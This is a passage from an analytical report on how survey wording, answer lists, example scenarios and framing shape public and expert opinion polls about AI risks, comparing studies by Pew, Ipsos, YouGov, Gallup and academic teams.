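This is very close to the observed 50% and 20%. Now suppose the proportions were reversed, so that 64% of people had society in mind, and that each group answered as before:

Agree: 0.36 × 62 + 0.64 × 31 ≈ 42

Disagree: 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 39 ≈ 29

The lead for benefits would fall from about 30 points to about 14 without anyone changing their mind about either subject. A questionnaire's introduction might produce a shift of that size if it could make people think about society.

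It might also produce much less, because Second Raven did not assign people to the groups at random. People may think about society because they already distrust AI, in which case prompting others to do so would not make them sceptical. The interviewer also asked for reasons after people had answered, so some may have come up with reasons to fit their answers. Second Raven's claim that what respondents had in mind "entirely" determined the outcome goes well beyond this evidence.

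The finding also does not explain Ipsos's figures. Second Raven described its overall result as familiar, but it found half as much disagreement as Ipsos. Even its group thinking about society reached only 39%, so no mixture of its two groups could produce Ipsos's 41%. Something else must have differed, perhaps the sample or the answer options. About 30% of Second Raven's respondents took neither side, compared with 17% of Ipsos's.

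There is better evidence that people judge AI's effects on themselves and on society differently. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) measured the two separately in six countries. Optimists about personal benefits outnumbered pessimists in four of the countries, but pessimists about the effects on society outnumbered optimists in three, including the United States. Because the researchers specified which effects they meant, the result doesn't depend on inferring afterwards what each person had in mind.

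Second Raven reported social worries about lost jobs, surveillance, misinformation and gains going mostly to large companies, so people thinking about society were not necessarily thinking about advanced systems. A consultation that asks about "AI and society" would probably collect more criticism than one that asks about useful products, but most of that criticism might still concern present harms.

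### Acquiescence bias

Ipsos's format is also prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever it says, out of politeness, haste or uncertainty. This would have inflated the 42% who agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Second Raven, which copied the statement, would have had the same problem.

To test for it, a pollster can show half the sample, chosen at random, the reverse statement, that AI has more drawbacks than benefits. Let p be the share who really think the benefits are greater, q the share who think the drawbacks are greater, and a the share who agree with either statement. In the simplest model:

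Original statement: agree = p + a, disagree = q

Reversed statement: agree = q + a, disagree = p

The share who would agree with either version, a, is the share who agree with the original statement minus the share who disagree with the reversed one. Suppose the original produced Ipsos's 42% agreement and 41% disagreement, and a hypothetical reversed version produced 51% and 32%. Then a would be 42 − 32 = 10 points, and people with a real opinion would lean towards drawbacks by 41% to 32%. So a near-tie on a single statement is compatible with a fairly clear lead for drawbacks. The model simplifies real behaviour by assuming that people either always agree or never do so, but comparing the two halves of the sample doesn't depend on that assumption.

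Pollsters can also avoid the problem by having people choose between opposing answers. Pew does this and also varies which answer comes first.

The Northern Irish consultation is exposed to acquiescence bias because it asks respondents to answer Agree, Disagree or Don't know to each of 56 proposed actions. Most people who respond to a government consultation have opinions, so they may acquiesce less than a paid survey panel. But with such a long list, some will start ticking Agree out of habit.

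### Changing the words at random

Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether the name of the technology affects opinion. They asked a random third of their sample whether AI requires careful management, another third whether robots do, and the rest about both together. Overall, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, and the differences between versions could have been due to chance. Together with their experiment on the ten technologies, this suggests that a term can change what people picture without changing their opinion. However, the test was weak because hardly anyone objects to careful management, which left little room for one version to win more support than another.

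The same survey included a question on whether automation and AI would create or destroy jobs. Some respondents saw no time frame, and others saw one of 10, 20 or 50 years. The time frame made no detectable difference to the answers either, which is mildly surprising given how much of the argument about AI concerns near and distant effects.

Capability did seem to matter. Zhang and Dafoe asked people whether they supported developing AI, and then whether they supported developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning roughly machines that outperform people at most kinds of paid work. Average support was 0.24 points lower for the second, on a five-point scale. The drop is modest, and because everyone answered both questions, it is weaker evidence than random assignment would give. Still, it suggests that some people who welcome AI in general are more wary when the question specifies a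 very capable kind, which a consultation on "AI" could miss.

YouGov tested a policy question in April 2023, soon after more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some AI development. It had already run a poll that mentioned the letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% had supported a pause. Critics suspected that the wording had helped. YouGov therefore divided a new sample of 1,000 adults at random among three versions:

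| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only, no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| With the letter and its warning | 61% | 19% |
| With the letter, its warning and critics' replies | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. That is reasonable, but with about 333 people per version, chance alone could produce a seven-point gap. The warning could have added ten points or none.

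The larger change was between the two polls, with support under the original wording falling from 69% to 61%. The first poll was taken just after the letter's release and opened by asking whether AI would surpass human intelligence. In the second, people had already answered questions about human extinction. Either the news or the earlier questions could have caused the drop, and a government that quotes a single poll result will not know which.

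Support was lower when pollsters proposed something firmer than a pause "on some kinds of AI development". In one poll, listed in a collection by the research group AI Impacts, 49% supported a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it. An advocacy group that favours caution sponsored the poll, so sponsor bias is unlikely to explain the lower figure. Different samples might explain it, but people may also plausibly care more about what a policy does than about the paragraph introducing it.

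The most thorough recent experiment tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinion. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had Americans read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommendation systems. Half the readers got a version that used human-like language, saying for example that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half read instead about "the mechanisms behind them". Both groups answered questions before and after reading, about subjects including work, responsibility for harm, loss of control and AI's effect on society.

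For each technology and each outcome, the effect of the language is the difference between two changes:

effect = (after − before, human-like text) − (after − before, plain text)

Hou and colleagues then calculated Bayes factors to distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data would be if the language had an effect and if it had none. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control, and was inconclusive for the other.

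To check whether opinions could change in one sitting, the researchers had a fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society, a result about 147,000 times as probable if the articles had an effect as if they had none. They also lost confidence in safety testing, but this result is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which could explain some of the change. The evidence on loss of control was inconclusive, though one might have expected the strongest reaction there.

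What the articles reported therefore mattered more than whether they gave machines human traits. Human-like descriptions did not make ordinary readers more worried about losing control, which counts somewhat against the psychological half of Krafft and colleagues' argument. The legal half is unaffected, because a definition in a statute determines which systems a regulator may inspect, regardless of how readers react to it. Hou and colleagues also point out that little can be learned from one session about the effects of reading such language in the news for years.

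### How much depends on the question

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five 2026 surveys of American adults, all based on random samples. It excludes polls of people who sign up to answer surveys. Such polls can be badly wrong; one found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew's random sample found 3%. YouGov and Hou and colleagues also used participants who had signed up, but this matters less for comparisons between randomly assigned groups than for the percentages each poll reports.

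Negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, people judged AI's likely effect on the country over the next decade. Gallup (2026) and Quinnipiac University asked whether AI does, or will do, more harm or more good. Gallup's negative figure comes from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

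| Survey | Positive | Negative | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Gallup | 9% | nearly 40% | about half |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17% | 42% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac | 34% | 55% | 11% |

The fifth survey, by Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, found that 17% of respondents thought AI was extremely bad for society and 2% thought it was extremely good.

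Gallup and Quinnipiac asked about much the same thing, yet the positive share was nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's poll. Roser observes that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, which shrinks the positive share. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every poll, but by different margins. Depending on the poll, a minister could accurately report a margin of more than five to one or about eight to five.

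Roser's title is also a little too sweeping. When pollsters asked about products and services, Second Raven found a 30-point lead for benefits in October 2025, and Ipsos found a near-tie. Neither survey would have met Roser's sampling standard, but the subject probably mattered too, since most of the five surveys Roser compared asked about society, the country or daily life. A safer conclusion is that Americans are negative about AI's wider effects however they are asked, and may be positive about the tools they use.

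Pew's surveys show that opinion can also change a lot while the wording of the question stays the same. *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Before asking in 2021, Pew briefly explained what AI was, and its question was about AI "computer programs". Pew had dropped the explanation and that phrase by December 2022, when the share was almost unchanged at 38%. By the summer of 2023 it had reached 52%. The wording was identical in those last two surveys, so it cannot explain the 14-point rise. ChatGPT had been released in November 2022.

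Pew's figure has barely moved since then, but in Gallup's surveys the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, after two years in which attitudes had been improving. So the choice of survey can affect the apparent trend as well as the level. An official could report that public concern had levelled off three years ago or that it had suddenly started rising, depending on which survey they used.

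Trends in concern about extinction are harder to measure. In 2023, 46% of YouGov's respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race". In September 2026, 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Concern has very likely grown, but the 27-point difference is not a reliable measure of the increase. Quinnipiac asked about a possible threat to survival, which is a weaker claim than the end of the human race, and it called random telephone numbers, while YouGov used an online panel.

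### Testing the questions first

Many academics who survey the public about AI have less experience of writing questions than Pew or Gallup. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) examined 44 of these academics' papers. Thirty-eight reported no testing of the survey materials before data collection. Fourteen claimed a representative sample, though they used the term inconsistently. Only six had an author from the Global South. Tahaei and colleagues concluded that such surveys tend to carry Western assumptions about ethics and values, and want researchers to write questions with the communities they study.

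They also ran a pilot survey, with 282 usable responses from six countries, that asked people to write down stories they had heard about AI. While preparing it, they learned that in Japan "stories" could mean either true events or rumours, so even a correct translation could produce two kinds of answer. They discarded 12 responses that looked AI-generated or copied from the internet, a problem that any consultation with free-text boxes now faces.

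Some of the criticism is about reporting, and researchers may test a questionnaire without mentioning it. Tahaei and colleagues did not show that better preparation would have changed any particular result, and they left out polling organisations like Pew. Their case for testing is still a good one for governments, which could try out a draft consultation on a few dozen people at little cost. Trial readers would quickly spot a confusing word, but they are less likely to notice a missing topic unless someone asks them what worries them about AI before they see the form.

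## Experiments on examples, risk lists and scenarios

To learn what worries people before they see the form, officials can ask an open question, which people answer in their own words. Officials more often start with a list of risks, as the European Union did in its 2020 consultation on AI. Whether they start with an open question or a list affects which risks rank highest, as do the order of the questions, the number of boxes for each kind of risk and the examples people read beforehand.

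### Recalling a risk and recognising one

To answer an open question, people have to think of a risk, decide that it is the kind of answer officials want, and find words for it. Someone who reads "AI used in a cyberattack" on a list only has to decide whether it is worrying. People will therefore pick listed risks that they would not have thought of themselves. In 2023, for example, Britain's Office for National Statistics showed the public a list of ways AI might harm people's lives. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that the fourth most common choice was worse customer service. Few people would probably have given that answer to an open question about the dangers of AI.

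A list also determines how finely each kind of risk is divided, which can change the ranking by itself. Suppose 100 people each tick their greatest worry, and 60 worry most about present harms and 40 about advanced systems. If officials list discrimination, privacy, fraud and lost work separately but put advanced systems in one box, the four present harms might get 15 ticks each and advanced systems 40. If they instead put present harms in one box and split advanced systems into loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception, present harms would get 60 ticks and the others might get 10 each. Officials could therefore truthfully report either advanced systems or present harms as the most-ticked concern.

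When people can tick as many boxes as they like, dividing a risk into several boxes makes them seem more concerned about it. If one kind of risk has four boxes and another has one, someone who worries about everything will tick four boxes for the first kind and one for the second. Counting the ticks would then suggest four times as much concern about the first kind.

### Failures people foresaw and failures they missed

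In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) tested which risks people can foresee without a list. In August 2025 they gave 960 American adults short stories about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Two stories illustrated each of 12 "failure modes", or recurring ways generative AI goes wrong, such as hallucination (making things up), poor or biased data, and malicious use. Eight specialists in responsible AI checked whether each story fitted its failure mode.

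Each story came in two versions. In one, participants read only about a task, such as asking Waso for nut-free recipes because a friend has an allergy, and then described something that could go wrong. In the other, they also read about a failure, such as a recipe containing a cereal with nuts, and judged how likely something similar was in real life. Everyone then described a possible consequence. Li and colleagues assigned people at random to one of 12 × 2 × 2 = 48 conditions, with 20 people in each. One person's answer can therefore move the result for a single condition by five percentage points, so the overall patterns are more reliable than the results for any one story.

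Among people who read only about the task, 27.8% foresaw a poor or unsatisfactory answer and 26.7% a hallucination. Few thought of malicious use, improper collection or use of data, companies being unclear about a model's limits, or unplanned uses of a system, though Li and colleagues had written stories about each of these risks. In one, a bored reader asks Waso for fun places to visit nearby, and Waso replies with a real person's address, email and phone number.

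Li and colleagues think people foresee failures they have seen in chatbots' answers and overlook those that start with a company's earlier decisions. This is plausible for their sample, since 93% used generative AI. The few non-users raised improper use of data more often. The result for malicious use is weaker evidence because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, most of the stories cast the reader as Waso's user, and people may not readily imagine themselves doing wrong. Stories about the victim of a fraud might have produced different answers.

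People who read about a failure mostly thought it likely. They rated failures in how people use AI as the most likely, although these were not the failures participants most often thought of unprompted. For instance, everyone who read about students handing in essays written by Waso thought it very likely. People who do not mention a risk therefore do not necessarily think it improbable.

Before reading the stories, participants also explained their opinion of generative AI's overall impact. About 43% wrote only positive things. Job losses came up in 12.8% of answers, environmental damage in 11.6% and loss of creativity or critical thinking in 10.4%. In response to the stories, participants named a much wider range of harms, including injury, financial loss and trouble at work. The harms they named depended mainly on the setting. The allergy story and a story about a pub-style trivia night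 illustrated the same failure of common sense, but people associated the first with bodily injury and the second with wasted time and false beliefs. Within each story, people tended to name similar harms whether or not they had read about the failure.

An official who illustrates a consultation with an example set in a benefits office will therefore probably hear about wrongly refused claims, even if the consultation mentions none. An example set in a biology laboratory may have a similar effect, but Li and colleagues did not test one. Their stories were about chatbots and a game, and none involved an AI agent pursuing its own goal, so the study cannot show how readily people foresee loss of control.

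Stories can also leave out risks. Li and colleagues omitted AI's demand for energy and other resources because it does not usually show up in a single conversation. More than a tenth of their participants still raised the environment when answering the general question.

Li and colleagues also suggest that realistic stories make risks seem more likely. Tolsdorf and colleagues had earlier asked about chatbot risks without such stories, and people thought most of them unlikely. But the two teams asked different people about different things, and Li and colleagues had no comparison group that rated the same risks without stories.

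### Named risks and described products

A smaller study seems to point the other way. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) surveyed 139 students, most of them on AI-related courses, at one private American university. The students rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5. They also read ten descriptions of AI products, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits, and rated how risky each was. The researchers had a particular risk in mind for each product but did not name it.

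Students' concern averaged 3.70 for the named risks and 2.98 for the products. The largest drop was for psychological harm, from 3.63 for the named risk to 2.38 for the matching product, an assistant that manages tasks and routines. Concern about bias fell much less, from 3.37 for the named risk to 3.10 for a platform that ranks job applicants, and that difference could have been due to chance.

Yu and colleagues conclude that students know the risks by name but often fail to recognise them in practice. A more charitable explanation is that the questions ask about different things. A question about privacy covers anything an AI system might do with personal data, whereas a question about a smart-home assistant covers one product with obvious benefits. A student could reasonably be very worried about the first and only a little about the second. Every student answered both sets of questions,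 and the design cannot separate a failure to recognise a risk from a reasonable difference of opinion.

The published figures also show that the gap depended on what people had studied:

| Students | Named risks, average | Described products, average |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science (48) | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Data science and analytics (68) | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Other subjects (23) | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Students from other subjects showed almost no gap overall. On autonomous weapons the gap was reversed, as they gave 2.74 to the named risk and 3.61 to a description of drones that respond to threats automatically. Twenty-three students are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes sense if a label means more to people who have been taught what it covers. Most people who answer a public consultation haven't been taught this, which is a reason to avoid terms like "algorithmic bias", as Pew does.

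The vague label "General AI risks" got the lowest rating of the 12, at 2.99, although it logically includes the other 11. The next lowest was bias, at 3.37. If officials group every danger from advanced systems under one broad heading but list each present harm separately, respondents might look less worried about advanced systems than they are.

The difference between the two studies probably comes from what the researchers asked people to do with a scenario. Li and colleagues either asked what could go wrong or described a failure. Yu and colleagues described a product that was apparently working as intended. Government papers on AI often do the same, as Northern Ireland's did. If officials want such examples to bring out concerns, they should ask directly how the system might fail.

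### How many people worry about catastrophe

Far fewer people name AI as a threat to human survival unprompted than say the threat concerns them when asked about it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said it concerned them at least somewhat. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, had earlier asked Americans and Dutch people an open-ended question about the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. Only about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI.

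Prompting probably accounts for some of this tenfold gap, but the two questions also set very different standards. Quinnipiac named both AI and the danger, and counted anyone who was at least "somewhat" concerned. The Observatory's survey gave people only three places, so someone quite worried about AI could still fill them with other threats, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Opinion may also have changed between the surveys, especially after the Hugging Face break-in.

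The 73% figure is more useful to a minister who wants to know whether voters would accept a law on frontier AI, though it would be better to ask about the law itself. The smaller figure is a better guide to how many people are likely to raise the subject unprompted, for example in a consultation's free-text box.

AI researchers show a similar contrast. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked them "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 answers, which the team sorted by hand. The most common subjects were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

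In 2023, AI Impacts had asked researchers a very different question, which was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them put the probability at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

These results are compatible. A researcher who thinks that AI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and is almost certain to spread misinformation might name misinformation as the greater worry. If every researcher held this view, none would name existential risk as their greatest worry in response to the open question, but all would give it a 5% chance in response to the other. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by Karanam, a member of the team that ran the 2024 survey, therefore goes further than its data when its title answers "Our survey suggests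 not". The survey shows only that few researchers put that threat first.

The team also needed a list to sort the open answers, although respondents never saw it. Several of its 51 categories concern highly capable AI. Besides the 3.4% for existential risk, Karanam reports 4.0% for alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human values and under human control), 2.0% for advanced AI and 1.0% for disempowerment. One answer could go into up to three categories, so the four together account for between 4.0% and 10.4% of answers. AI Impacts' question, by contrast, combined extinction and disempowerment. Some answers filed under malicious use may also have been about weapons or large cyberattacks.

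Present harms were also split into many categories. Karanam notes that nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, far more than mentioned any one of the four. Highly capable AI would remain a minority concern in this survey even if all the answers about it were combined, but a headline reporting "up to 10%" would give a rather different impression from one reporting "3%".

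The same researchers also chose from a list of harms taken from the Office for National Statistics survey. Their three most common choices were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When asked an open question, only 4.0% had raised privacy and 1.1% the sourcing of training data. Because the same people answered both questions, differences in who responded cannot explain the gap. It may still be partly because the list allowed several choices while the open question asked for "one thing". An open question in that form avoids suggesting an answer, but it doesn't record respondents' second-greatest worry.

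Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as forecasters and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of its questions seemed to assume an existential-risk perspective. If many sceptics did the same, their absence would have raised the average probability, but one refusal does not show how many did.

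AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 2023 survey by citing its measures against this kind of bias and its 15% response rate, compared with 4% for the open-question survey. O'Donovan and colleagues put their own rate at 7.6%. That is the share of the 99,516 people they invited who started the survey, while the 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3%. By either measure, more than 90% of the researchers they invited are missing from the results, compared with about 85% for the 2023 survey.

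O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". That is a reasonable political position, but a tally of researchers' greatest worries from 2024 cannot establish it, because governments routinely prepare for dangers that few people would name first.

### Experts with a list of 24 risks

The framing of a question affects specialists' answers too. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts and held three rounds between September and November 2025, using a list of 24 risks.

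The experts judged the risks in two ways, with quite different results for "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers people trusting AI too much:

| | Severity | Top concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Experts in the particular risk | All experts, about all 24 risks |
| What they judged | How much harm the risk would cause within five years | Which risks they were most concerned about causing harm within five years |
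| How they answered | Spread 100 points across five levels, from negligible to catastrophic | Chose three |
| Rank of overreliance | 20th | 8th |

The wording explains some of the gap. Overreliance could be extremely common without often being catastrophic, so an expert might well call it concerning but not severe. The severity scale may also have contributed. It covered ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democracy, but none was clearly about losing skills or becoming dependent on a machine.

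The respondents also differed. Between 34 and 163 experts rated the severity of each risk, depending on how many said they knew the subject, whereas any respondent could choose overreliance as a top concern. An expert on cyberattacks may worry about overreliance after seeing colleagues trust a chatbot too readily. Saeri and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar risks may be more salient and that the scale may have missed things experts cared about, but they cannot tell how much each contributed. They have published their data, so other researchers could at least compare the same people's answers to both questions.

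Ranks can also make small differences look large. The five risks rated most severe had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, a difference hardly large enough to show that one is worse than another.

The way the list divided the risks mattered here too. Weapons and cyberattacks came first among the top concerns, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Disinformation and influence got 22.1%, and a separate item on the loss of a shared sense of reality got 21.6%. The share who chose at least one of these two is:

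22.1% + 21.6% − (share who chose both)

The share of experts who chose at least one of the two items must lie between 22.1% and 43.7%. Unless most of the experts who chose one also chose the other, a combined item would have ranked above weapons and cyberattacks. But weapons and cyberattacks could also have been combined with "dangerous capabilities", which 21.6% chose. Saeri and colleagues admit that these two overlap, and that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Between 26.8% and 48.4% of experts chose at least one of them. The order of the top concerns therefore depends partly on how the list's designers divided the risks into items.

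Listing a risk does not guarantee that people can judge it properly. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate 24 risks. One concerned the welfare of AI systems themselves, but the severity scale only described harm to people, property, institutions and the environment. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, and the researchers left the risk out of their charts.

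### A briefing that takes immediate concerns first

Some surveys give people background information before asking for their views, which should make the answers better informed but also gives the designers more influence. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025. Respondents read a short introduction to AI and then arguments for and against a series of proposed policies.

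The introduction does mention that bad actors might use advanced AI to take down energy grids or seize control of weapons, and that humans might be unable to control highly autonomous systems. But it calls these concerns "long term or hypothetical", adds that other experts think they are exaggerated, and leaves them for later. It then turns to "immediate concerns" about AI already in use, such as errors, bias, fake videos and stolen data. At that point, it doesn't say that some experts think these concerns are exaggerated too.

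Starting with familiar problems is a sensible way to explain a difficult subject. But before respondents considered any policy, they had read that one group of risks was distant and disputed, a label that the Hugging Face break-in has since made harder to defend. They then spent much of a 20-minute survey on the other group, which could have influenced how they understood "AI" and "harm" in later questions. They may also have been tired by then. Everyone read the introduction in the same order, so the survey can't show whether any of this changed their answers.

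The order matters less than the content of the first proposal, which 79% supported. It would require AI programs to be tested before they are used for decisions that significantly affect people, such as hiring, lending and eligibility for benefits. The tests would cover compliance with regulations, professional good practice, data security and bias. An official who cited the 79% as support for testing frontier models before release would be overstating the result, because neither the examples nor the tests were about dangerous capabilities. However, 83% found one argument for the proposal convincing, and it included a warning of harm to millions "even in ways we can't yet anticipate". Some supporters may have had larger dangers in mind, but the survey recorded only that they were in favour.

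Concrete cases seem to have helped the argument for testing. Forty-seven per cent of respondents found it very convincing that software for detecting benefit fraud had wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom lost their homes. Only 33% said the same of an argument about bias, which cited research and a loan program but did not describe anyone's experience. The two arguments concerned different harms and came at different points in the survey, so the example may not explain the gap. Between 59% and 69% also found each argument against testing at least somewhat convincing, although only 20% opposed the proposal in the end.

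### One option called "safety"

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. A proposal could aim to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Its authors could be government authorities or technology firms, and it could apply nationally or internationally.

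Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's choices. The calculation for safety is simple:

effect of safety = share of safety proposals that people chose − share of innovation proposals that people chose

The difference was about 12 percentage points (roughly 56% against 44%), about four times the effect of either other feature. It ranged from 22 points in Britain and 21 in Germany to three in India and one in China, where it could have been due to chance.

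This is good evidence that people in most of these countries prefer a proposal described as protecting them to one described as promoting innovation. But when people choose safety, or tick human oversight in Northern Ireland's questionnaire, their answer does not show which harms they have in mind.

Everyone in the experiment read a short introduction to each of three subjects, the workplace, policing and warfare, before comparing proposals about them. Lundgren and Tallberg mentioned lost jobs and disrupted labour markets in the workplace introduction, and bias, over-policing and violations of privacy in the policing one. The warfare introduction came closest to the risks of advanced systems. It mentioned weapons that operate with "limited or no human oversight", arms races and doubts about human responsibility. None of the three mentioned AI that resists human control or helps an amateur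 make a pathogen.

Safety nevertheless had almost the same effect in all three areas, at 12 points for the workplace and policing and 14 for warfare. Perhaps people want protection from whichever harm they have just read about. Or they may prefer caution in general, or simply like the word "safety". The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because it never set one kind of safety against another.

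The two aims were also not quite equivalent. "People's safety against AI harms" identifies who would benefit and implies there is something to fear, while "technological innovation in AI" leaves out what anyone would gain. Lundgren and Tallberg anticipated this problem and tried to correct it by describing benefits, including productivity and economic growth, as well as risks in each introduction. That should have helped, though "new medical treatments from AI" would have competed more strongly with safety than "innovation" did.

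Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that several major powers' approaches to regulation are out of line with what citizens want, and they single out the American emphasis on innovation. On the broad choice between safety and innovation, their data support this conclusion for the United States, where safety led by 17 points. But a government could claim to be following public opinion whether it wrote strict rules on biased hiring software and none on frontier AI, or the reverse.

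Separating the two would not have required a much larger study. Lundgren and Tallberg could have replaced the single safety option with three, such as protection from unfair decisions, from job losses and from AI that people cannot control. Their respondents judged 256,302 proposals, so each of the four options, including innovation, could still have appeared in about 64,000.

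## Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms

Many critics of the AI industry think governments are already choosing between protecting people from unfair decisions and protecting them from AI that nobody can control, and are choosing badly. This is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms.

In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses extreme risks, quotes this line in order to answer it. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that technology companies talk about existential risk to look safety-minded, which reduces pressure on them to deal with harms they already cause. On this view, political leaders use the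 same talk to cover their failures on present problems.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, explained how this could work in practice. In the institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, she said that OpenAI asks for rules on artificial general intelligence, or on models above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". The example is dated because companies now sell models that would exceed many such thresholds, but a law about dangerous capabilities would still not cover a biased hiring tool. West's version of the hypothesis is the hardest to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone to stop caring about bias. Voters could be as worried as ever about hiring software, and the legislature could still pass its only AI bill on something else.

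The opposing view is that people who worry about one kind of AI harm tend to worry about others too. PauseAI UK, which wants a pause in AI development to avoid human extinction, marched in London in February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's existing harms. About 300 people took part, in equal numbers from each group. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march a great success in bringing together two historically opposed camps. One reason to expect such alliances is that someone who has seen a company release a product with one dangerous fault may more readily believe in another.

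If warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms, someone who has just read that AI might end the world should rate discrimination and job losses as smaller problems than before. If worries about different risks go together, those ratings should stay the same or rise.

### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested these predictions on 10,800 people in three survey experiments in 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited all participants from Prolific, an online panel, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

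In each study, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. Each headline had a short lead text under it. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question combined how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they used all three questions.

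The table shows the effect of reading the catastrophe headlines, compared with reading none. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four positive results.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
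|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

As expected, the headlines strengthened beliefs about catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Study 3 also measured capability on a ten-point scale, where the increase of 0.31 was not statistically significant after the correction. Five of the six estimates for immediate risks are positive, so if anything, people who had read about catastrophe thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

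The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, the only result in the table that supports the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms. It narrowly missed significance after correction (adjusted p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi tried to replicate it in Study 3 with a larger sample and got a small increase. Their reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for that increase, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely among the Americans in Study 3. But half the participants in Study 2 were British, and everyone in that study rated only one statement of each kind, whereas participants in Study 3 rated them all. A small effect among Britons, or with the shorter questionnaire, remains possible.

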